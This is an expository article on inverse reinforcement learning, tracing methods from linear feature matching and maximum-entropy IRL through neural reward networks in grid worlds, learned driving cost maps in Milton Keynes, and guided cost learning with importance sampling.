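# Neural reward functions in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and what can be learned from few demonstrations

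## Inferring a reward from demonstrations with hand-chosen features

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, a person performs the task, and the algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain what the person did. Some of the robotics literature calls this problem inverse optimal control and uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

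Inferring a reward from demonstrations is useful because people can often perform a task without being able to write down its aim. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and the nearness of pedestrians. Both could drive, but they were not confident they could put numbers on this trade-off. Engineers in that position tend to adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Another advantage is transfer, since a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward stays valid, as Arora and Doshi (2018) argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Much of the later experimental work bears on how far this holds for rewards learned from data.

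Until about 2015, most IRL methods computed the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of a state that a researcher chose by hand. Neural networks then replaced these features. Most of the mathematics for fitting the reward stayed the same, and it is easiest to understand in the linear case.

### The inverse problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of the cars on a stretch of road. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state from the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward R(s) scores each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay.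 A demonstration is a recorded trajectory, the sequence of states and actions as an expert does the task. Given the rest of the decision process, IRL infers the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, the policy's action in every state must lead to next states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition for every policy, since all states then have the same value. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and proposed choosing the reward that favours the observed policy over the alternatives by the widest margin, which can be found with a linear programme. This heuristic selects one reward but does not remove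 the underlying ambiguity, which remains in every method described below.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions directly, without learning a reward. Abbeel and Ng noted that most earlier work on learning from demonstrations took this approach. They chose to learn the reward instead, arguing that the field of reinforcement learning treats the reward as the most compact and transferable definition of a task.

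### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward has the form R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k known features, each scaled between 0 and 1, and w is an unknown list of weights. A policy's expected total reward is then w·μ, where μ is the list of its expected discounted feature totals. Two policies with the same μ therefore earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the expert's feature totals to within ε performs to within ε of the expert, even though it doesn't know the expert's reward.

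Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats that policy by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the pool, and searches for new weights under which the expert beats every policy in the pool. It repeats this until the margin falls below ε. The output is a set of policies. A person can pick one by inspection, or the program can mix them at random. Abbeel and Ng said explicitly that the algorithm need not recover the expert's true weights and that their guarantee covers only performance.

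They also bounded the number of demonstrations m that suffices for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The bound depends on the number of features, k, but not on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. It is also very loose. With 15 features, it requires about 19,000 demonstrations to keep the error within a tenth of the largest possible total with 95 per cent confidence. In their driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng also used 15 features, but only one two-minute demonstration for each of five driving styles, and the learned policies looked like the demonstrated style in every case. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the "nice" driver and +0.234 for the "nasty" driver, who hit as many cars as possible. This evidence is limited because the researchers chose each final policy by eye and had no true reward to score it against.

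### The maximum-entropy model

Matching feature totals leaves a gap. When the expert is imperfect, many different mixtures of policies give the same totals, and the matching condition offers no reason to prefer one to another. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, closed the gap with a rule from statistical physics and information theory: among all probability distributions that fit the constraints, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds the fewest preferences of its own. For a world without randomness, the rule leads to a formula for the probability of a whole trajectory τ:

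p(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

Here f(τ) is the list of feature totals along the trajectory, θ is the list of reward weights, and θ·f(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. The partition function Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(τ)) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely. One extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7, so the model allows for mistakes but makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward rare.

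Because Z sums over whole trajectories, the probability of each route depends on how its reward compares with that of every other route. Earlier probabilistic methods normalised at each decision separately, which could give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from one place to another, and two of them share their first stretch. A model that splits probability evenly at each junction gives the lone route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, and these shares change on the return trip. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third in both directions.

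Fitting the weights means making the demonstrations as probable as possible. Averaged over the demonstrations, the log-likelihood is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

where f̃ is the average of the demonstrated feature totals. Its gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ p(τ) f(τ)

or, in words, demonstrated feature totals minus the totals that the model expects. If the drivers in the data use motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up; if they turn left less often than it predicts, the weight on left turns goes down. At the optimum the two sides agree, so the fitted model also satisfies Abbeel and Ng's matching condition. In a world without randomness the likelihood has no false peaks for the search to get stuck on.

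The second term takes the most computation because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing the trajectories by using two passes. The backward pass starts at the end of the task and computes a partition function for each state and action, and the ratios of these give action probabilities. The forward pass then starts at the beginning and computes visitation counts, the expected number of visits to each state under the model. Multiplying these counts by the features gives the expected totals. Both passes require the transition probabilities.

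The data came from GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering twelve weeks and over 100,000 miles. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described a route: miles on each class of road, speed and number of lanes, and counts of each kind of turn. After discarding bad recordings, the researchers trained the model on a fifth of the trips, roughly 1,850, and tested it on the other 7,403. Given a trip's start and end, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's for 78.8 per cent of the distance. A model that assumed drivers take the fastest road reached 72.4 per cent, and the best competing IRL method 77.7 per cent. The 6.4-point gain over the fastest-road model suggests that learning the drivers' preferences improved modestly on the obvious guess.

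### Three paths, and the trouble with one demonstration

Suppose, for example, that there are only three paths, each described by two features: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). An expert gives four demonstrations, taking A twice and B and C once each. The average feature vector of the demonstrations is (0.75, 0.5).

With both weights at zero, each path has probability 1/3 and the expected features are (0.667, 0.667). The gradient is (0.083, −0.167), which pushes the first weight up a little and the second down. The weights converge to θ = (0, −0.693), where exp(θ·f) equals 1 for A and 0.5 for both B and C. Z is then 2, and the path probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which match the observed frequencies.

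The first weight ends at zero even though three of the four demonstrations had the first feature. B and C differ only in that feature, and the expert chose them equally often, so no reward on it is needed to explain the data. A feature's frequency alone does not show a preference, because it depends on which alternatives were available.

If the expert gives only one demonstration, of A, the averages become (1, 0), and matching them requires A to have probability 1. No finite weights can do this, because exp of a finite number is never zero, so B and C always keep some probability. Weights of (1, −1) give A a probability of 0.67, (5, −5) give 0.993, and (10, −10) give 0.99995. The likelihood keeps increasing as the weights grow without limit. The demonstration doesn't determine the direction of the weights either, because keeping the first weight at 0 and lowering only the second also moves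 the probability of A towards 1.

The usual remedy is a regulariser, a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights (an l1 penalty), the single demonstration of A gives θ = (0, −2.89) and A a probability of 0.9. Reducing the 0.1 to 0.01 changes the second weight to −5.29. A penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights gives about θ = (0.65, −1.88), so the first feature, which had zero weight under the l1 penalty, now affects the reward. The demonstration determines the rough direction of the weights, but their size and whether the first feature matters at all depend on the penalty.

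In Bayesian terms, each penalty is a prior that describes which rewards are plausible before any demonstrations are seen. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that relates the penalty to the amount of data. If the true feature averages are known only to within some margin, the maximum-entropy problem becomes the same likelihood problem with an l1 penalty, which is stronger for features whose averages are less certain. With few demonstrations the margins are wide, so the prior should be strong.

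### What the choice of features put into the reward

Hand-chosen features were a much stronger prior than any penalty, because a weighted sum can express only those preferences for which someone has supplied a feature. The taxi model had no feature for traffic or the time of day, though the drivers worked at all hours, so a mile of a given kind of road had the same reward at rush hour as at midnight.

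In *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014) recorded matches with motion capture and looked for a reward that would explain where a good player places the ball. They designed the features by hand. They divided the opponent's half of the table into nine zones and gave each a feature. Another feature switched on when the ball flew faster than 10 metres per second, their threshold for a smash. Two more rose as the ball bounced closer to the edges of the table. Because balls close to the body are hard to return, one feature measured how near the ball would pass to the opponent's elbow. It extended the ball's path beyond the bounce and took the exponential of minus the distance between that path and the elbow, so its value was 1 for a ball aimed straight at the elbow and fell towards 0 on either side. A learning algorithm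 could hardly have discovered the importance of the elbow from one recorded game, but Muelling and colleagues had already supplied the feature, so the algorithm only had to learn its weight.

Spin, however, had no feature, because the researchers could not measure it well and gave the players rackets that suppressed it. No setting of the weights could therefore have represented a preference for spin.

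The expert data came from a single competitive game, in which one club player won 41 of 75 rallies. Games by weaker players and cooperative games served as the contrast. Muelling and colleagues tried three IRL methods. Under all three, the expert's held-out rallies scored higher than those of every other player, even without the feature for winning the point. They concluded that the reward had captured the expert's strategy, but their results support a more limited claim. Under all three methods, one of the beginners scored closer to the expert than the second club player did, although the beginner had lost by wider margins. The reward seems to measure how closely a player's style resembles the expert's, which is only weakly related to skill.

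Using fewer, better features reduces the number of demonstrations needed, as Abbeel and Ng's bound suggests and one of their experiments shows. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 regions and gave the algorithm one feature per region. In a second version they also specified which regions carried any reward, though not how much, and the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's performance. If every state and action instead has its own feature, the weighted sum can represent any reward, but k, the number of features, becomes enormous, and nothing learned about similar states carries over to a state that no demonstration visits.

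Researchers tried to loosen the restriction well before deep networks came into use. Boosting methods built a nonlinear reward by adding simple functions one at a time, each correcting the errors of the sum so far. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced a method that built features from logical combinations of simpler components, and compared it with one of these boosting methods. In 2011 Levine and colleagues modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, so the reward could depend nonlinearly on the features. Someone still had to choose the features or components that these methods started from. Muelling and colleagues considered the 2010 method for table tennis but decided against it, partly because they would still have had to specify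 the relevant components beforehand.

### Random outcomes and causal entropy

The formula p(τ) = exp(reward)/Z holds when each action has one certain result. For worlds with random results, Ziebart and colleagues proposed an approximation in 2008 that multiplies each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its transitions. They assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Under this approximation, the probability of an action is proportional to the expected exponentiated reward that follows it, so it depends on how much the reward varies as well as on its average.

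An agent might have to choose between a safe option with a reward of 1 and a risky one with a reward of 4 or −4, each equally likely. The risky option's average reward is 0, so the safe option is better. The exponential of the safe reward is 2.7, while the average of exp(4) and exp(−4) is 27.3, nearly all of it from exp(4). The trajectory formula therefore predicts that the agent takes the risky option 91 per cent of the time, because it in effect treats the outcome as something the agent can choose.

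The error also distorts the learned reward. Suppose a sensible expert takes the safe option 73 per cent of the time. With the other two rewards held fixed, the trajectory formula reproduces that behaviour only if the reward for the lucky outcome is about 0.68, when its true value is 4. The learned reward would therefore greatly understate how much the expert values winning.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, supplied the correction, which is to maximise causal entropy. This sums the randomness of the agent's choices, each conditioned only on what the agent knows when it chooses. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the ordinary entropy of a trajectory into the causal entropy of the actions and the entropy of the transitions. A model that maximises the sum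 favours actions merely because their results are unpredictable. Maximising only the causal entropy removes this bias.

In practice the change comes down to the order of two operations. The trajectory formula exponentiates the future reward and then averages over outcomes, while the causal model averages first:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

with the sum running over actions, and the probability of an action equal to exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). In the example the gamble is now worth its average of 0, and the safe option gets e/(e + 1), or 73 per cent. For linear rewards the gradient keeps its form, demonstrated feature totals minus expected ones. Where nothing is random the two models coincide, so the road network, which Ziebart and colleagues had treated as deterministic, needed no correction. On a robot whose gripper sometimes slips, the choice of model can matter.

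Gleave and Toyer also derive the causal model as ordinary maximum likelihood, without the matching condition. The reward can then be any function with adjustable parameters, including a neural network, rather than only a weighted sum of features.

### Demonstrations, trials and prior data

IRL papers often claim sample efficiency, which can mean needing few demonstrations of the task, few trials (runs of the learning agent or robot in its environment), or little prior data (demonstrations of other tasks, or models already trained). A method can need little of one of these and a lot of another.

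The early work shows that the number of demonstrations is only one measure of what a method needs. In their grid experiments, Abbeel and Ng said they were mainly interested in how many times the expert must demonstrate the task, but they also gave their algorithm the transition probabilities, and it solved a complete planning problem at every round. Muelling and colleagues had no usable model of a human opponent and ran no trials, so they used recordings of other people playing the same game.

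| | Features | Demonstrations | Trials | What else the method relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, driving | 15 | One of two minutes per style | None on a real car | A driving simulator; 30 rounds of planning per style |
| Ziebart and colleagues, taxis | 22 | About 1,850 trips | None | A complete road map |
| Muelling and colleagues, table tennis | 20 | 55 rallies by one expert, with 20 more held out | None | Games by six weaker players; cooperative games |

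An estimate of how much information a method needs to learn a reward should include its hand-chosen features. These encode knowledge that engineers gathered over years of driving or playing, which sample counts leave out.

The table lists no trials because planning replaced them. Each gradient step needs the feature totals that the current reward would produce, and a computer can calculate these from a road map or a simulator without moving anything. There is no such map for a robot arm pouring from a cup, so the robot has to run again each time the reward changes to measure the totals. A method that needs only a handful of demonstrations may therefore still need many trials.

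## A neural network in place of the features: the grid-world experiments of 2015

The linear maximum-entropy method uses the features only at the end of each gradient step, to convert the difference between demonstrated and expected visits into changes in the weights. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) uses a neural network for this conversion and keeps the rest of the method.

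A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function, which here replaces negative sums with zero. This network receives the features of a state and returns one number, the reward. A large enough network can approximate almost any function, so nobody has to decide beforehand how to combine the features.

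### One iteration of Deep Maximum Entropy IRL

Training starts from random weights θ. In each iteration, the network first computes a reward r(s) for every state on the map.

The algorithm then solves the planning problem for these rewards by soft value iteration, which repeatedly applies the causal model's equations for Q(s, a) and V(s), here without discounting. It starts with V at 0 for the goal and minus infinity for every other state. The first sweep gives finite values only to the states next to the goal, and later sweeps reach states farther away. The sweeps continue until the values converge, and the converged values give the policy's action probabilities.

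Next, the algorithm uses the policy to compute E[μ(s)], the expected number of visits to each state. It places a probability of 1 on the start state and moves that probability through the map step by step, according to the policy and the transition probabilities. It removes any probability that reaches the goal. E[μ(s)] is the sum of the probability at state s over all steps.

Finally, the algorithm subtracts these counts from the demonstrated counts μ_D(s). The difference is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward of that state. If the expert visits a cell 0.8 times per demonstration and the model expects 0.3 visits, the reward there should rise. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight affects a network's output, passes the difference back through the layers. By the chain rule, the full gradient is

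∂L/∂θ = Σ (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) · ∂r(s)/∂θ

with the sum running over states. The first factor comes entirely from planning and the second entirely from the network, so a researcher can change the network's design without touching the planner.

The linear method is the special case of a network with a single linear output and no hidden layers. Its reward is r(s) = θ·f(s), so ∂r(s)/∂θ is just f(s), and the gradient becomes

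Σ μ_D(s) f(s) − Σ E[μ(s)] f(s)

which is demonstrated feature totals minus expected ones, as in the work of Ziebart and colleagues. With hidden layers, ∂r(s)/∂θ itself changes as the weights change. The likelihood can then have false peaks, which the linear version does not have in a world without randomness. Wulfmeier and colleagues also added a penalty on large weights, which plays the same role as the regularisers for linear rewards.

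### Objectworld

The first test used Objectworld, a benchmark from Levine, Popović and Koltun's 2011 paper *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. It is a 32 by 32 grid scattered with coloured objects, where the agent can step in four directions or stay put. A cell has a positive reward if it is within three cells of an object of colour 1 and within two cells of an object of colour 2. If it meets only the first condition, the reward is negative. All other cells have a reward of zero, and any other colours are distractors. For each cell, the algorithms receive either the distance to the nearest object of each colour or a set of yes-or-no features for whether that distance is below 1, 2, 3 and so on.

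A weighted sum cannot represent this reward even with the right features. Let a be 1 when a cell is close enough to colour 1, and b be 1 when it is close enough to colour 2. Suppose the reward is +1 when both hold, −1 when only a holds, and 0 otherwise. To fit the cells where only one condition holds, a must have weight −1 and b must have weight 0. The sum then gives −1 to the cells where both hold, which should have +1. One hidden unit fixes this. The unit h = max(0, a + b − 1) equals 1 only when both conditions hold, and −a + 2h is the correct reward in all four cases. Training a neural network can find such a unit without anyone specifying it.

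The demonstrations came from a program that followed the best policy for the true reward but chose 30 per cent of its actions at random. Under the maximum-entropy model, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, but these random actions were equally likely everywhere, so the demonstrations did not quite fit the model. Levine and colleagues had set an easier test by drawing their demonstrations from the maximum-entropy model itself. Their 30 per cent randomness was in the environment, where an action sometimes moved the agent in a different direction, and they gave their algorithm the probabilities of these moves. The scores in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

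Both groups scored the learned rewards by expected value difference. This is how much less true reward an agent would collect by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true reward. A perfect score of zero doesn't imply that the learned rewards match the true ones, because doubling every learned reward leaves the best policy, and therefore the score, unchanged. The metric requires a known true reward, which limits it to artificial tasks.

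Wulfmeier and colleagues measured the score on the training map and on new maps with the objects in different places. On a new map, the reward function stays fixed and the planner computes a new policy, so this is an early test of reoptimisation. The test is mild because the new maps have the same kinds of objects, the same features and the same rules of movement.

The 2015 experiments compared a network with two hidden layers against the linear method and the Gaussian-process method. The linear method performed poorly regardless of the number of demonstrations. On both the training maps and new ones, the Gaussian process did well with only a few demonstrations, while the network started out worse and caught up as the number grew. Wulfmeier's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning via Imitation, Simulation, and Adaptation* (2018), describes these sample sizes, typically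 below 100 demonstrations, as a challenge for deep networks. In the 2011 experiments, the Gaussian process matched the performance of the true reward from 16 demonstrations of eight steps each, which covered at most 128 of the 1,024 cells.

The Gaussian process needed so little data because its assumptions suit Objectworld. It assumes that cells with similar features have similar rewards, and it learns a relevance weight for each feature, with a penalty that favours small weights. In Objectworld the reward changes only at a few distances and most of the colours can be irrelevant, so both the similarity assumption and the penalty help. The network makes weaker assumptions, so it has to learn more from the data. In further tests with more distracting colours, it also overfitted slightly more than the Gaussian process.

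Wulfmeier and colleagues considered the need for extra demonstrations a minor drawback because robots can collect data easily, and because the amount of computation the network needs doesn't depend on how many demonstrations it has learned from. The Gaussian process stores a set of reference points, and each training step inverts a matrix, which takes time that grows with the cube of their number. Levine and colleagues kept this manageable by using only some of the states as reference points, but a complicated reward needs many. The argument about easy data collection is weaker, because a robot can record its own trials unaided but someone has to give the demonstrations. Demonstrations are easy to collect mainly where people already do the task for other reasons, as drivers do.

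### Binaryworld

Wulfmeier and colleagues designed a second benchmark, Binaryworld, with a harder reward. Each cell is randomly red or blue, and a cell's nine features are the colours in the 3 by 3 block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are blue, and zero otherwise. A single feature carries little information about the reward, which depends only on the number of blue cells.

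A block of nine cells has 2⁹, or 512, possible colour patterns. Exactly four cells are blue in 126 of them, and exactly five in another 126. If four blue cells earn +1, five earn −1, and all patterns are equally likely, the best weighted sum gives each blue cell a small negative weight and accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the reward. It also gives its highest score to a block with no blue cells, whose true reward is zero.

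Unlike in Objectworld, the Gaussian process does poorly here because similarity between features is a poor guide to reward. Changing one cell from red to blue changes only one of the nine features, so the method treats the two patterns as having similar rewards. But if the change raises the number of blue cells from four to five, the reward goes from positive to negative. Two patterns with four blue cells each can also differ in eight of their nine features and still have the same reward. The Gaussian process therefore has to learn the rewards of the 512 patterns more or less separately. With 128 demonstrations, it found the right reward for some of the patterns that appeared in them but gave inaccurate rewards for those that didn't.

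A network can represent the rule compactly. If n is the number of blue cells, four hidden units are enough:

r = max(0, n − 3) − 3·max(0, n − 4) + 3·max(0, n − 5) − max(0, n − 6)

This equals 1 when n is 4, −1 when n is 5, and 0 for every other count. Each hidden unit only needs to give all nine features the same weight, so what it learns from one pattern applies to every other pattern with the same count. The network recovered the reward accurately on both the training map and new maps, and needed fewer demonstrations than the Gaussian process. A method by Choi and Kim that builds features from logical "and" combinations also did badly. Wulfmeier and colleagues calculated that it would need 512 combinations to describe the reward.

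The result shows that the number of demonstrations a method needs depends on how well its assumptions fit the reward, and Objectworld and Binaryworld favour different assumptions. Since they designed Binaryworld for this comparison, it doesn't show that networks generally need less data. Levine and colleagues had pointed out that a different kernel, the function a Gaussian process uses to measure similarity, would favour a different kind of reward. A kernel that compared the number of blue cells would have made Binaryworld easy. But to choose that kernel, a researcher would already have to know that the count matters, which is the kind of knowledge hand-chosen features used to supply.

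### Learning the features from raw maps

In both benchmarks the network still received hand-designed features. The distances in Objectworld and the blocks of nine colours in Binaryworld already contained the spatial information needed to compute the reward. In a further experiment, Wulfmeier and colleagues gave the network only a raw map of which object, if any, was in each cell.

To use such a map, the network needs information from neighbouring cells. A convolutional layer provides it by applying the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position. The new network had five layers, the first two with 3 by 3 filters and the others with filters one cell wide. It simultaneously learned the spatial features and how to combine them, from the same difference in visitation counts.

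The neural network had more weights to fit, so it needed more demonstrations than the version with designed features to approach the same performance. It could not have done better, because the true reward was calculated directly from the designed features. Wulfmeier and colleagues expected a greater benefit on real sensor data, where any features an engineer designs discard information.

The choice of filter size limited which rewards the network could represent. Two 3 by 3 layers in sequence cover a 5 by 5 block, which reaches two cells in each direction. That is more than enough for Binaryworld, but the rule for colour 1 in Objectworld extends to three cells. A network of this size could not represent that rule exactly, even though its policies came close to the best ones. The expected value difference can therefore be near zero even when the learned reward is wrong in some places.

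In these experiments, more data replaced some of the feature engineering. With designed features and a suitable kernel, 16 short demonstrations were enough for Objectworld. A network with the same features needed more, and a network with a raw map needed still more. Later uses of the method have also relied on large sets of demonstrations. Vijayakumar, Atmanand and Somayajula (2024), in *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel*, trained a similar network on 500 simulated dockings of a small boat. A path-planning program produced these demonstrations, so they required no human effort, but the network learned to imitate software whose objectives the researchers had already written down.

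### Driving in Milton Keynes

The Oxford group then applied the method to a task where people could provide thousands of demonstrations. In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) used recordings from 13 people who drove a modified golf cart along the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes over a year. They cut more than 120 kilometres of driving into over 25,000 demonstrations of about 15 metres each. Most stretches appear in two or three demonstrations because the pieces overlap, and without overlap there would be about 8,000.

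Two laser scanners on the cart measured the surroundings. The researchers divided an area of 25 by 25 metres into 10,000 cells, each a quarter of a metre wide, and gave the network three numbers for each cell: the mean height of the laser points, the variance of their height, and whether the scanners could see the cell. The network used these to compute a cost for driving through each cell. The researchers compared the network with a hand-made cost map that the group already used on its vehicles. That map marked cells with a large height variance as obstacles and widened each obstacle to allow for the size of the cart.

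They trained three networks. The plain one followed the 2015 design. The second used pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small neighbourhood, so an obstacle that shifts slightly still produces a similar response. Pooling helps with distant objects, where the laser points are sparse, but loses exact positions. The third, a multi-scale network, ran one branch with pooling and one without in parallel and combined their outputs.

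The real drivers' costs are unknown, so expected value difference could not be computed. The researchers instead measured how well each map predicted the paths in a test set, using the negative log-likelihood of the driven paths and their distance from simulated paths. They also checked whether each map could separate paths that people had driven from artificial paths that ended in a collision. For each network, they set the cost threshold so that no collision path passed as safe, and counted how many drivable paths the map wrongly rejected. Lower numbers are better in every column.

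| Cost map | Negative log-likelihood | Distance from driven paths | Drivable paths rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 78.13 | 0.284 | 44.1% |
| Plain network | 69.35 | 0.221 | 47.1% |
| Pooling network | 69.73 | 0.230 | 100% |
| Multi-scale network | 65.39 | 0.200 | 20.6% |

All three networks predicted the drivers better than the hand-made map did, which is unsurprising because training optimises the log-likelihood directly. Wrongly rejecting drivable paths matters more for a vehicle, and here the plain network did slightly worse than the hand-made map, while the pooling network rejected every drivable path. Only the multi-scale network improved on the hand-made map, with half as many wrong rejections. Thousands of demonstrations were not enough by themselves to achieve this improvement, and the engineers had in effect moved their effort from designing features to designing the network.

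The test probably overstates how well the learned maps perform. The researchers assigned the overlapping pieces to the training and test sets at random, so many test paths must have covered some of the same ground as training paths. The results are therefore weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar streets.

They also tilted one scanner by about one degree in the data to imitate a calibration error. The hand-made map then showed false obstacles and rejected 97.1 per cent of the drivable paths, while the multi-scale network rejected 52.5 per cent. However, they had trained the network on the miscalibrated data and had not adjusted the hand-made map. Training can evidently compensate for a constant sensor error, but the experiment doesn't show that a trained network would cope with an error that was not in its training data.

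### Where the demonstrations give no information

The driving experiments showed a weakness that had not appeared on the small grids. The gradient at a cell is the difference between demonstrated and expected visits. Where neither the drivers nor the planner goes, both counts are zero, so the network receives no correction. It has to extrapolate from the terrain people drive on, and Wulfmeier's thesis reports noisy costs and false obstacles as a result.

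Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, responded by using the hand-made map again. They first trained the network to reproduce that map, which supplies a target for every cell, and then refined it with the demonstrations. In the version of this experiment that Wulfmeier reports, the distance from the driven paths was 0.286 for the hand-made map, 0.218 for a network trained on demonstrations alone, and 0.182 for one that started from the hand-made map. The journal version, *Large-scale cost function learning for path planning using deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), emphasises rare cases such as stairs, slopes and underpasses. A rule based on height variance can classify a gentle slope as an obstacle and a flight of stairs as passable. The refined network distinguished the two, although the evidence is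 limited to a few example scenes.

The learned maps also marked the ground as impassable from about 13 metres ahead of the cart. The researchers had cut the recordings into pieces of about that length, so the planner went further than any demonstration did, and training raised the cost of the cells beyond that distance. The high cost therefore reflects how the researchers prepared the data rather than the terrain or the drivers' preferences. Wulfmeier presents it as a possible safety feature, since it limits how far the vehicle relies on its sensors.

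### Known dynamics and countable states

Deep Maximum Entropy IRL changed how the reward is computed but kept the planner's requirements. Soft value iteration needs the transition probabilities, which the Oxford group wrote by hand as a set of moves between neighbouring cells. It also updates every state many times for each new version of the reward, which is feasible for 10,000 cells that describe only the cart's position. The model therefore left out speed, and it treated the surroundings as static, so it could not learn how drivers slow down for pedestrians.

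Adding more variables quickly makes the sweep impossible. With 16 headings and 10 speeds, the same grid would have 1.6 million states. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and dividing each into only ten levels gives 10¹⁴ states. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) addressed both this problem and the lack of a known model for the arm by training the cost from samples of the robot's motion.

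## Guided cost learning: training the network without a model of the robot

In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel kept the maximum-entropy model and the neural network but replaced the planner with trials on the robot. They worked with costs, so the likeliest trajectories are those with the lowest cost:

p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

Here c(τ) is the sum of the costs the network assigns along the trajectory τ, and Z is the integral of exp(−c(τ)) over all trajectories. Z cannot be computed by planning for a robot arm, so Finn, Levine and Abbeel estimated it from a limited number of motions the arm had actually made.

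### Estimating the partition function from samples

A plain average over the recorded motions would give the wrong answer, because a controller produces some motions far more often than others. Importance sampling corrects for this by dividing each sample's contribution by q(τ), the probability density with which the controller produces that trajectory. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the integral unchanged:

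Z = ∫ exp(−c(τ)) dτ = ∫ q(τ) · [exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ)] dτ

The right-hand side is the expected value of the ratio in brackets when trajectories come from q, so the average ratio over M samples is an estimate of Z. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the N demonstrations, with this estimate in place of Z:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ c(τᵢ) + log [ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ) ]

The first sum runs over demonstrations and the second over samples. If wⱼ is the ratio for sample j and W is the sum of all the ratios, the gradient is

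∂L/∂θ = (1/N) Σ ∂c(τᵢ)/∂θ − Σ (wⱼ/W) · ∂c(τⱼ)/∂θ

This is again a demonstrated term minus an expected one, but weighted samples replace the planner's visitation counts. Each training step lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of each sample in proportion to its share wⱼ/W.

Suppose two samples have costs of 1 and 3 and sampling densities q of 0.5 and 0.1. Their weights are exp(−1)/0.5 = 0.736 and exp(−3)/0.1 = 0.498, which give shares of about 0.60 and 0.40. Without the division by q, the shares would be 0.88 and 0.12. The controller produces motions like the second only a fifth as often as motions like the first, so each one has to count for more.

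The formula exp(−c(τ))/Z is the trajectory model of 2008, which assigns too much probability to lucky outcomes when actions have random results. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, note that the transition probabilities do not depend on the network's weights, so they cancel out of likelihood ratios and need not be known. The bias remains, though, and Gleave and Toyer regard guided cost learning as well-founded only when each action has one certain result. An arm moving through free space comes closer to meeting this condition than an arm inserting a peg that sometimes catches on the rim of a hole.

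### Where earlier methods took their samples

Other researchers had already used samples to avoid the planner. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a baseline policy and looked for the distribution over trajectories that stays as close as possible to the baseline while matching the expert's feature totals to within a margin. The solution is

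P(τ) = Q(τ) · exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

where Q(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the baseline. Q(τ) is the product of the baseline's action probabilities, U(τ), and the transition probabilities. If the robot collects samples with some other policy π, the same transition probabilities appear in the density of each sample and cancel. The weight is then U(τ)/π(τ) · exp(θ·f(τ)), which contains nothing about the dynamics. The margins act as an l1 penalty on the reward weights, as in the result by Dudík and Schapire that Ziebart and colleagues had used.

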